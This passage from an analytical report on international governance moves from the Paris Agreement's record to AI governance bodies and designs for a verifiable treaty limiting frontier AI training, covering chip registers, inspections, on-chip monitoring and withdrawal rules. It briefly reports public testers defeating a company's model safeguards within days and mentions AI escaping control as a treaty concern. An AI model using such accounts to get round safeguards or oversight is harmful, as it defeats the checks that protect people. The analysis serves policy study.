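Ani Dasgupta, head of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, blamed political leaders for the result rather than the Paris Agreement. That is fair in one sense, since the agreement continues and every pledge still stands. But its designers relied on political pressure instead of penalties, so when leaders won't apply that pressure, there is little else to hold countries to their pledges.

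### How much has the Paris Agreement helped?

Projected warming has fallen since 2015, but estimates of how much differ. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) puts the projection at the time of the Paris Agreement at 3 to 3.5°C by 2100. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that the NewClimate Institute helps to run, calculates that the policies of 2015 would have led to 3.6°C. The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank, gives about 4°C in its *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025). The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's latest figures.

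| Projection | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Around 2015, ECIU | about 4°C |
| Policies of 2015, NewClimate Institute | 3.6°C |
| When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP | 3–3.5°C |
| Policies of 2026, Mail & Guardian | 2.8°C |
| Pledges of 2026, fully met | 2.6°C |
| Pledges and net-zero targets, fully met | 2.1°C |

Officials presenting UNEP's 2025 report said that projected warming under current policies had fallen by about 1°C since 2015, according to Health Policy Watch. UNEP's own range for 2015 implies a smaller fall of 0.2 to 0.7°C. Small year-to-year changes are even weaker evidence of progress. A new method of calculation accounted for a third of the improvement between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The outlook worsened slightly in 2026, partly because the United States formally left the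 Paris Agreement and partly because researchers revised past emissions upwards, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*.

Emissions data make it possible to check progress without relying on forecasts for 2100. Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, but by only 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *Opportunity has ‘been lost’ to meet 1.5C warming limit without ‘overshoot’* (2026). At the earlier rate, emissions in 2025 would have been about 9 per cent higher. This slowdown is a real improvement, but emissions need to fall, and the pandemic and slower economic growth also contributed to it.

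Cheaper clean energy probably explains much of it. Chinese manufacturing has cut the price of solar panels by about 90 per cent in a decade, according to e-mc2.gr's *'A shift no country can ignore'*. DW's *Paris Agreement 10 years on* reports that the world now has more than four times the solar capacity that forecasters predicted in 2015. BP expected that year that non-fossil sources would provide 38 per cent of the world's electricity by 2035, but they had already passed 41 per cent in 2024.

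ECIU's *How they got it wrong* treats such comparisons as evidence that the Paris Agreement transformed the energy system, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Energy forecasters had been underestimating solar power for years before Paris, so a forecast from 2015 is a poor guide to what would have happened without the agreement. Solar prices were also falling steeply before 2015. Germany had guaranteed generous payments for solar power from 2000, and Chinese companies had built huge factories to meet the demand. Those were national policies that neither country needed a treaty to adopt.

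The case for the agreement is that it changed what governments and investors expected. A company that expects most large economies to cut emissions for decades has good reason to build another battery factory, and cheaper batteries then make the next pledge easier. Net-zero targets, which hardly any country had before 2015, now cover about 70 per cent of global emissions. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, according to its summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). But many of those policies are national and might have existed without the agreement.

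Technology and national policy therefore probably deserve most of the credit. The agreement probably deserves a smaller share, for making governments' plans more similar and more predictable. Nobody can measure the shares properly, but recent evidence supports this view. The latest pledges barely changed the forecast, while solar power kept growing faster than almost anyone expected. As Mohamed Adow of the think tank Power Shift Africa said in the National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*, "The technology is racing ahead while political leadership is dragging its feet".

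### Deep but fragile, shallow but durable

New START worked better than the Paris Agreement while it lasted. It set exact limits, and the United States and Russia stayed within them. But each country accepted limits only because the other did, so the treaty could not survive either one leaving. Pledges under the Paris Agreement depend much less on each other. The United States has left, and the remaining members still have pledges and report on them. The agreement is easier to maintain partly because it requires so little of its members.

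Expiry terms also made a difference. New START ended on a fixed date, and because the United States and Russia had already used its one extension, they needed a new agreement to keep binding limits. The Los Angeles Times reported that they were still talking and agreed to restore high-level military contacts on the day it expired, but they had no new treaty ready. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement have no expiry date and continue to bind each member unless it withdraws. Three failed reviews and a failed summit have damaged them but not ended them. Governments that expect their relations to get worse should prefer a treaty without an expiry date, although the United States and Russia might never have accepted permanent limits on their own forces.

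More time and better science have not made up for the lack of enforcement on climate change. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed on the UN climate convention in 1992. More than three decades later, they could not agree to mention fossil fuels, the main cause of climate change, in a joint statement. Negotiators can try again next year in Ethiopia. UNEP estimates that five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level would add about 0.1°C to peak warming. That harm would be gradual, whereas a breakdown in nuclear relations could do far more damage within hours.

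Climate negotiators have also been helped by solar panels and batteries, which made it cheaper to cut emissions. Countries now make some cuts out of self-interest, whether or not others do the same. In the earlier game between two countries, this is like raising the benefit of holding back. No invention has similarly raised the benefit of giving up nuclear weapons. A government that gives up warheads still has to trust its rivals or be able to inspect them, and since February the United States and Russia have had no treaty that lets them inspect each other.

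## What can today's institutions do about advanced AI?

The European Union is the only international body that can fine an AI company or order it to take a model off the market, and it can do so only in Europe. The others study AI, bring governments together or collect promises. Governments have created almost all of these others since 2023, apart from the talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014.

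### Who is watching the technology?

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue for governments, eleven months after its members agreed on the idea (dpa-AFX, 2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members, who first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. They found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems. They also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found little evidence about whether any of them work.

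The AI panel will report every year, whereas the IPCC takes six to seven years to complete each assessment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The AI panel is faster partly because governments must approve the IPCC's summary but not the AI panel's text. However, this also means that no government has to accept the AI panel's findings.

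The panel reviews existing research and does not test models itself. Its mandate excludes military AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its findings. Neither of the two leading AI powers was among the donors, which were Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund.

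The *International AI Safety Report* covers much of the same ground. Twenty-eight countries commissioned it at a British summit in 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Experts who met in July 2026 thought the two reports had helped bring views of the risks closer together. But the reports are not fully independent, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other.

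National institutes have more direct access to the models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, to test their models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. These arrangements are voluntary, and neither institute can stop a release. Both governments have dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Chesterman sees the name changes and the 2025 Paris summit, which many attendees compared to a trade show, as part of a wider change of mood.

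The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with a seat for all 193 UN members. It has a strong claim to legitimacy, but it cannot make binding decisions. Before the meeting, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. A UN majority may therefore not press for limits on dangerous models, because many governments are more worried about being left out of AI. The Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

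### Binding law in Europe

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, and it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Most major companies have signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply, according to Chatham House.

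In the summer of 2026 the EU delayed another part of the law, the duties for high-risk systems, by 16 months, although the transparency rules took effect on 2 August. The high-risk category mostly covers uses such as screening job applicants, so the delay is weak evidence of how willing the EU is to regulate the most capable models. France and Germany's earlier lobbying to weaken the requirements for these models is better evidence of reluctance. Chatham House finds that European governments have since moved further from safety towards competitiveness, partly because they fear an American backlash.

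The Act has a useful way to keep up with technology. It presumes that a model poses a *systemic risk*, which brings the strictest duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, but the Act covers only one market, so a company that trained a dangerous model in California and used it only there would probably not break the Act.

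The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can choose how to apply this to private companies and need not apply it to national security. They report to a conference of members, which cannot punish anyone. The treaty is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because most democracies could comply with it without changing much.

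### Voluntary promises

The United States relies mainly on voluntary schemes. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would test the security of their models. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly rules out a licence requirement. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not specify what officials should do with a model in those 30 days, beyond deciding whether it belongs in the scheme. In September, US companies also accepted a voluntary code.

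Voluntary schemes can work while companies and governments care about them, but they are easy to neglect. In 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed a code of conduct for AI developers called the Hiroshima Process, and it updated the code's reporting system in May 2026. When G7 leaders met with the heads of several AI companies a month later, the leaders' joint texts did not mention the code.

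Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The incident alerts are the most valuable part because they could warn other companies when one has a near miss.

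On 30 November, according to his office, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. It would cover human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is a sensible choice because it includes both the United States and China, and it reformed bank supervision within months of the 2008 crash. But it works by consensus, and national bank regulators already had legal powers when its leaders met after the crash. Britain would start without such powers over AI, since Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

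### China's new organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it on 16 July 2026. The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026).

The agreement's stated aim is to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, but Beijing has mostly presented the organisation as a way to help developing countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping said it answered the call of the Global South. He also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. The UN calculated in 2024 that about a hundred countries belonged to none of the seven most important AI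 initiatives and only the G7 countries belonged to all of them, so it is easy to see why the organisation would appeal to developing countries.

The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. By the end of June 2026, 24 participants, including the EU, had signed its non-binding declaration. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and the Chinese organisation in July, so smaller countries may not have to choose a side. But neither group has set limits on what frontier developers may build.

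### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The UN panel, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty all leave out military AI. The main forum for it is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have been discussing *lethal autonomous weapons* since 2014. Once activated, these weapons can choose a target and attack without anyone approving the strike. The person who activated one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The existing laws of war apply to these weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically.

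A UN investigator called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons in 2013. A group of government experts has met since 2017 and has spent much of that time arguing over what counts as an autonomous weapon and what "meaningful human control" requires. Chesterman observes that governments more able to deploy the weapons have generally been less willing to accept even voluntary commitments.

By November 2026 the experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it should be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and Brazil, Austria and five others proposed formal negotiations at the treaty's review conference in Geneva. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that organisers cancelled some formal sessions because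 Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and that delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words.

The conference ended on 21 November. Governments gave the experts two more years, with a mandate to develop an instrument rather than just discuss one, and to recommend whether it should be binding. Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. If the experts finish on time, 15 years will have passed since the UN investigator's warning. Governments took the same time to get from the first warning about the ozone layer to rules in force.

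The consensus rule explains much of the delay. In October, 163 states supported a call in a UN committee to negotiate an instrument, but any single member of the weapons convention can block it. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as Canada did with landmines. After talks under the same convention had produced only a weak agreement, Canada invited willing governments in October 1996 to write a ban, and they signed a treaty 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left because they feel threatened. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also lack major military powers, at least at first, but it might still discourage companies and smaller armies from using the weapons.

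### How the bodies score

The table gives a rough judgement of what each body can do in December 2026, based on its present powers rather than its plans. It leaves out the Manchester Compact, which is only a proposal.

| Body | Notice | Decide | Enforce | Revise | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | some | little | little | strong | strong |
| UN Global Dialogue | little | little | little | little | strong |
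| International AI Safety Report | some | little | little | strong | some |
| British and American institutes | strong | little | little | strong | little |
| EU AI Act | some | strong | strong, in Europe | some | some |
| Council of Europe treaty | little | some | little | little | some |
| US voluntary schemes and Paris Call | some | little | little | some | little |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | little | untested | little | untested | some |
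| Autonomous weapons talks | some | little | little | little | strong |

The bodies that know the most about new models have little international legitimacy, and the most legitimate ones have no power over companies. This would matter less if they worked closely together. The national institutes do some joint testing through an international network, but no treaty obliges an institute to warn other governments when it finds a dangerous ability in a model, and it might hesitate to if the ability had military uses.

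### An hour of company spending

Many people judge the gap between governments and companies by how much each spends. Chatham House makes this comparison. The EU's AI Act, finished in 2024, came with €1 billion for enforcement and implementation, and in 2023 the British government promised its AI institute £100 million over two years. Industry estimates put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026.

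The companies' spending comes to about $60 million an hour. At that rate, the British institute's £50 million annual budget would have covered about one hour, and the EU's whole €1 billion would have covered less than a day.

Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity, though. Most of the $527 billion goes on data centres and chips, which the companies need to serve customers. A regulator doesn't have to match it, just as a food inspector doesn't need a supermarket chain's budget. The figures also cover different periods, and the comparison is between one national institute and one law on one side and a worldwide industry on the other. Brussels lobbying is a closer comparison, because both sides are paying for influence over the rules. The digital industry reportedly spent $175 million on it in 2025, nearly three times the British institute's yearly budget.

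Legal power often matters more than money. A regulator that can demand documents and require tests can make companies pay for much of the work. Britain's institute could not have blocked a release even with ten times the funding. Regulators still need money to hire experts and buy computing power. Chatham House finds that most regulators have too little of either to test frontier models themselves, so they depend on what developers tell them or choose to show them.

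### Why Washington and Beijing are stuck

The United States and China could do more than any other countries to limit dangerous AI, but Chatham House thinks their rivalry has stalled talks on global governance. As Leicht points out, the American government can regulate most frontier AI at home. At present it would rather protect its companies from regulation, including by US states. It sees AI as a source of both economic growth and military strength, and it prefers groups it leads, such as Pax Silica, to UN bodies where it has one of 193 votes.

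China regulates its own companies more strictly, although the Carnegie Endowment attributes this mainly to the government's wish to control information. China objects to inspections that would give outsiders access to a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone would need in order to copy the model.

Beijing also objects to US trade controls. The United States put the technology company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment in 2022. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others (InfoCom, *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI*, 2026). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the China-based World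 Internet Conference, argues that such controls have not stopped AI from spreading and leave less room for cooperation. It calls for a global system centred on the UN. Such a system would also suit China, which usually gets more support from developing countries at the UN than the United States does.

These complaints rest on a belief that the winner of the race could gain an advantage that its rival would never make up. A government that believes this faces something like a two-country game in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Most other countries do little to change these incentives. Those without frontier developers tend to want access to American or Chinese technology, and pressing for strict rules could put that access at risk.

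The deadlock is only partial. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese academic commentary, credited the meeting with making discussion of AI more practical. The two governments also agree that AI should spread quickly through the economy. The chair's statement from Shanghai called innovation the "core driving force" of AI development, and American officials speak similarly. Unfortunately, agreeing to go faster does not help them agree on restraint.

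### Do companies or governments hold the power?

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed, companies might still be making the important decisions. Chesterman argues that a small number of them decide what to build, how fast to build it, which safeguards to add and when to release it. They also control much of the computing power and expertise that a government would need to check their work. Governments have a further reason to leave them alone because large parts of the economy now depend on their success. Chesterman's best illustration is the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In it, governments committed to making their own laws on digital technology comply with human rights, but only "called on" companies to respect those rights.

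He does not think states have become powerless. American export controls have limited who can buy the most advanced chips, and governments can still regulate markets and punish firms. But a new government can reverse its predecessor's policies. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping controls on chips.

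Events in 2026 suggest that the American government has more power over AI companies than it chooses to use for safety. In February the Pentagon clashed publicly with Anthropic, which did not want the military to use its Claude model for lethal decisions or mass surveillance of Americans. In June Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. The government was willing to put heavy pressure on companies to remove limits on the use of AI. So at least in the United States, AI companies hold some of their power because the government chooses to leave it with them. Countries that host no frontier developer have much less choice, although a large market such as the EU can set conditions for access.

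Chesterman makes his argument in a review of *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. Maas is more hopeful, and rejects the idea that AI is too unpredictable or unstoppable to govern. He sees the existing mixture of laws, forums and institutes as a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge, and he doesn't propose a single world body. Such a system lets governments try different approaches and learn from each other. It can also include countries with very different values, and if one forum fails, others can carry on.

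The Carnegie Endowment made a similar case in 2024 but warned that overlapping bodies can leave gaps that nobody is responsible for, and that a government that dislikes one forum can move to another or start its own. Both have since happened. Military AI falls outside most of the new bodies, and China and the United States have each formed a group without the other.

Chesterman mainly objects that Maas writes about what "we" should do, using the word more than 400 times in the book, without explaining why those who hold power would want to do it. He accepts that weak agreements can be a reasonable start, since human rights law also began with broad participation and modest obligations. But human rights law took decades to develop, and there may not be that much time to govern AI.

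Maas's view applies best to detecting danger. Several institutes and scientific panels are more likely than one to catch a problem, and one body's mistake does little harm if the others disagree. The view applies less well to enforcement, because a developer can move to wherever the rules are weakest. A patchwork could still restrain companies everywhere, because a company that has to test a model for the European market has tested it for the rest of the world too, and may find it simpler to sell the same safe version everywhere. But the company could also launch the model elsewhere first, and by the time the model reached Europe, regulators there could do little about any harm it had already caused.

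## Could a binding agreement on frontier AI be made and checked in time?

The United States and China could probably have a binding agreement on frontier AI in force, with inspectors in the main data centres, in a little over a year if both treated it as an emergency. It would take nearly four years at the pace of an ordinary treaty, and more than a decade at the pace of the big nuclear arms treaties. All three estimates count from a joint decision to negotiate, which the two governments are not close to making.

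### Three designs

A *framework convention* is a treaty that sets a goal and establishes regular meetings of its members, who later add specific duties in separate treaties called protocols. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend one for AI. Governments could accept firm duties where they already agree and vaguer ones where they don't. That makes a framework convention the easiest design to sign, but the protocols may come late. The 1985 ozone convention had its protocol two and a half years later. The 1992 climate convention took five years to produce the Kyoto Protocol, which took another seven to come into force. Villalobos and Maas therefore want the convention itself to list the protocols and set deadlines for negotiating them.

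Scholefield and colleagues prefer a *conditional treaty*, which restricts a developer only if its model turns out to be dangerous. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to undergo periodic tests by a public AI safety institute during its development. If the institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review put the computing threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

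This design would leave most developers alone, but it depends on tests that are still unreliable. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A threshold based on capability, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack, would reflect the danger better than one based on computing power. But nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before training it, and tests after training can only identify a dangerous model that already exists.

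The third design is a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a full treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think companies are not on track to make artificial superintelligence safe. Their draft defines this as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until such a system could be built safely, possibly for decades.

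### How the draft treaty would work

The draft limits training runs by the number of computing operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developer reports code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10²³ | Banned |

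These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times the draft's maximum. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times higher than that maximum, and models above it face extra duties rather than a ban.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone who owns chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a declared facility. Each government would have 120 days to find these chips, move them if necessary and submit a register. Inspectors would then monitor how owners used the chips, and would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

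The limit of 16 H100s is based on how long training would take. At a realistic rate, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster just below the limit could therefore train a small model easily, but a banned one only very slowly.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, while allowing work on specific uses such as drug discovery. A member that suspects a secret project can ask for a *challenge inspection*, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours.

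A member accused of breaking the rules has five days to explain itself. Penalties start with closer monitoring, confiscation of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, and the other members promise not to treat this as aggression. This threat might deter a small country, but few governments would believe it if the target were the United States or China, because carrying it out would mean attacking a nuclear power.

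The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could admit other members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore aims for worldwide membership and rewards members with access to chips that outsiders generally could not buy. Taiwan, where most of the chips are made, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

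The rules on challenge inspections have a serious flaw because the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence agencies to check on each other. But if those agencies found something suspicious in the other country, their government could not insist on an inspection.

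### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals that describe verification or enforcement in detail, and finds that many measures recur. These measures are at very different stages of development. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible method, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections, and finally devices built into the chips.

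Large data centres are the easiest part of an agreement to check. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Governments would have to look for those through sales records, mandatory reporting and whistleblowers.

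It is harder to tell what a chip is doing. The draft allows companies to run existing models, but they use the same chips to train new ones. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than running models did, so inspectors could allow only slow cables between them. They could also measure power use or rerun part of a declared job to see whether the result matched. But owners will not want foreign inspectors near their data and model weights.

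A secure device on each chip could report what the chip was doing without revealing the data. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop a device that could withstand a capable state that feared getting caught. Less secure versions might take months. Replacing existing chips with secure ones could take about four more years, though they think governments could retrofit chips in one or two years if they already knew where the chips were. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be switched off.

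The checks may also have to improve over time to remain as useful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that agree to pause. If their computing power keeps growing, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and its rival has less time to respond. In one example, the agreement can last only through month 18.9. The exact month depends on the assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible and a good reason to limit chip production during a pause. Scher and colleagues' draft permits such a limit but doesn't require one.

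### What nuclear inspections can teach

Nuclear verification has a better record than many people assume. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined agreements on non-proliferation, arms limits and nuclear tests, and found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind. Weaker predecessors did fail. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under an older type of IAEA agreement that concentrated on declared sites. The stronger agreements that followed have had few real tests, so their clean record is only modest evidence that they work.

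Governments accepted intrusive inspections only gradually. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to check their first arms limits, because Moscow thought inspectors would be spies. They accepted inspectors for medium-range missiles in 1987 and for long-range ones in 1991. IAEA inspections at first covered only research reactors. The agency gained much more power to look for hidden sites after the 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had been working on a bomb in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

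Baker concludes that governments should set up a limited system for AI early and make it easy to strengthen. The IAEA could adopt new inspection technology by majority vote, but changes that needed ratification took years longer. This is good advice, but moving from satellite monitoring to inspections of long-range missiles took 19 years. Iraq's nuclear program was also discovered before it had produced a weapon, whereas the first major failure of AI inspections might come too late to learn from.

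The methods for protecting secrets should transfer fairly well from nuclear inspections to AI. Under New START, the hosts put soft covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing the design. Baker also estimates very roughly that inspecting data centres would cost no more than countries already accept for nuclear plants. Intelligence agencies would probably be as important for AI as they are for nuclear weapons. The IAEA has investigated hidden nuclear facilities in four countries, and in three it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies.

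Other nuclear inspection methods have no equivalent in AI. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth or sampling soil, but a training run leaves nothing similar. Nuclear inspectors also never had to work out what a computer was calculating. But advanced chips are easier to track than uranium because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

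Software is also easy to copy. A government can destroy a warhead in front of inspectors, but deleting a model proves little, because its weights fit on a portable drive and another copy may exist. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's limit, and anyone could download many of them. Recalling these models would be much harder than preventing new ones, so the draft restricts their further training instead.

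### How would the limits end?

Governments are more likely to accept limits if they know how the limits could end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and finds that none specifies how members would know that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. The treaties mostly have rules for a country that wants to leave early.

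Finke calls a test for raising the limit on computing power a *relaxation condition*. A good one would reflect the danger, be easy to verify, respect national sovereignty and have worked in earlier treaties, but these aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but AI may be no safer by then. Governments could wait for a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one, and a good record with weak models is little evidence that stronger ones are safe. Progress in safety research is the best guide to the danger, but experts do not agree on how much would be enough. One company tested its safeguards for 3,000 hours, and nobody got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

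Finke therefore recommends starting the limits now and agreeing later on the conditions for relaxing them. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out those conditions, which would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Afterwards they would raise the limit in steps. This seems much safer than lifting it all at once, since developers might have accumulated many chips by then. Governments could also test the new models after each step before allowing larger ones.

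The weak point is the end of the five years. A government that wanted to resume the race could refuse every proposed condition and extension, and the limits would lapse, as those in New START did. Keeping the limits until members agreed to raise them would be safer, although fewer governments might then sign.

Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken about four months, so members would have time to react if an outsider started building one. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. That would make withdrawal much less dangerous, but a great power that had decided to leave would be unlikely to comply.

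### An illustrative timetable

Suppose the American and Chinese governments decide in January 2027 to negotiate limits like those in Scher and colleagues' draft. The table gives three possible timetables.

| Step | Emergency | Ordinary | Slow | When it can start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate the text | 6 months | 2 years | 9 years | At once |
| Ratify it | 3 months | 15 months | 40 months | After signing |
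| Register chips and place inspectors | 4 months | 6 months | 1 year | After entry into force, though agencies can look for chips at once |
| **Inspectors can check the limits** | **February 2028** | **October 2030** | **May 2040** | |
| Develop and install on-chip monitoring | 3 years | 5½ years | 9 years | At once, in parallel |
| **Chips can be monitored remotely** | **January 2030** | **July 2032** | **January 2036** | |

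The emergency column assumes that negotiators work about as fast as they did after Chernobyl, even though the text is far more demanding, and that governments meet the draft's 120-day deadline for registering chips. The ordinary column uses the Montreal Protocol's 15 months for ratification. The slow column follows START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which took nine years of intermittent talks and came into force in 1994. The remaining figures for these steps are guesses. For on-chip monitoring, the table combines the estimates for development and installation.

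Governments could save the most time by developing on-chip monitoring while they negotiate. If they waited for it before starting talks, even the emergency timetable would take just over four years instead of 13 months. They don't need to wait, because inspectors can check compliance until it is ready, for about two years in both the emergency and ordinary cases.

Scher and colleagues cite 2025 forecasts of when AI will be able to automate AI research, with median dates between 2028 and 2033. The emergency timetable finishes near the start of that range, the ordinary one in the middle and the slow one well after it. Each forecaster saw an even chance of automation coming before their median date. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on short research tasks doubled between March and October 2026, which is some reason to take the early dates seriously. An ordinary treaty might therefore arrive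 in time, but relying on that would be foolish.

A limit on computing power can also become outdated during the talks if the amount needed for a given result keeps falling threefold a year. A training run of 10²⁴ operations in October 2030 could then produce a model as capable as one that takes 6 × 10²⁵ in January 2027. Negotiators should therefore set the limit last or include a schedule that lowers it automatically.

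The two presidents could also agree on a temporary freeze while negotiators finish the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to the limits of a 1979 arms treaty for years without ratifying it. But an American president might need a new law to impose a freeze on companies, and without inspectors neither side could be confident that the other was complying.

### Cheating through better algorithms

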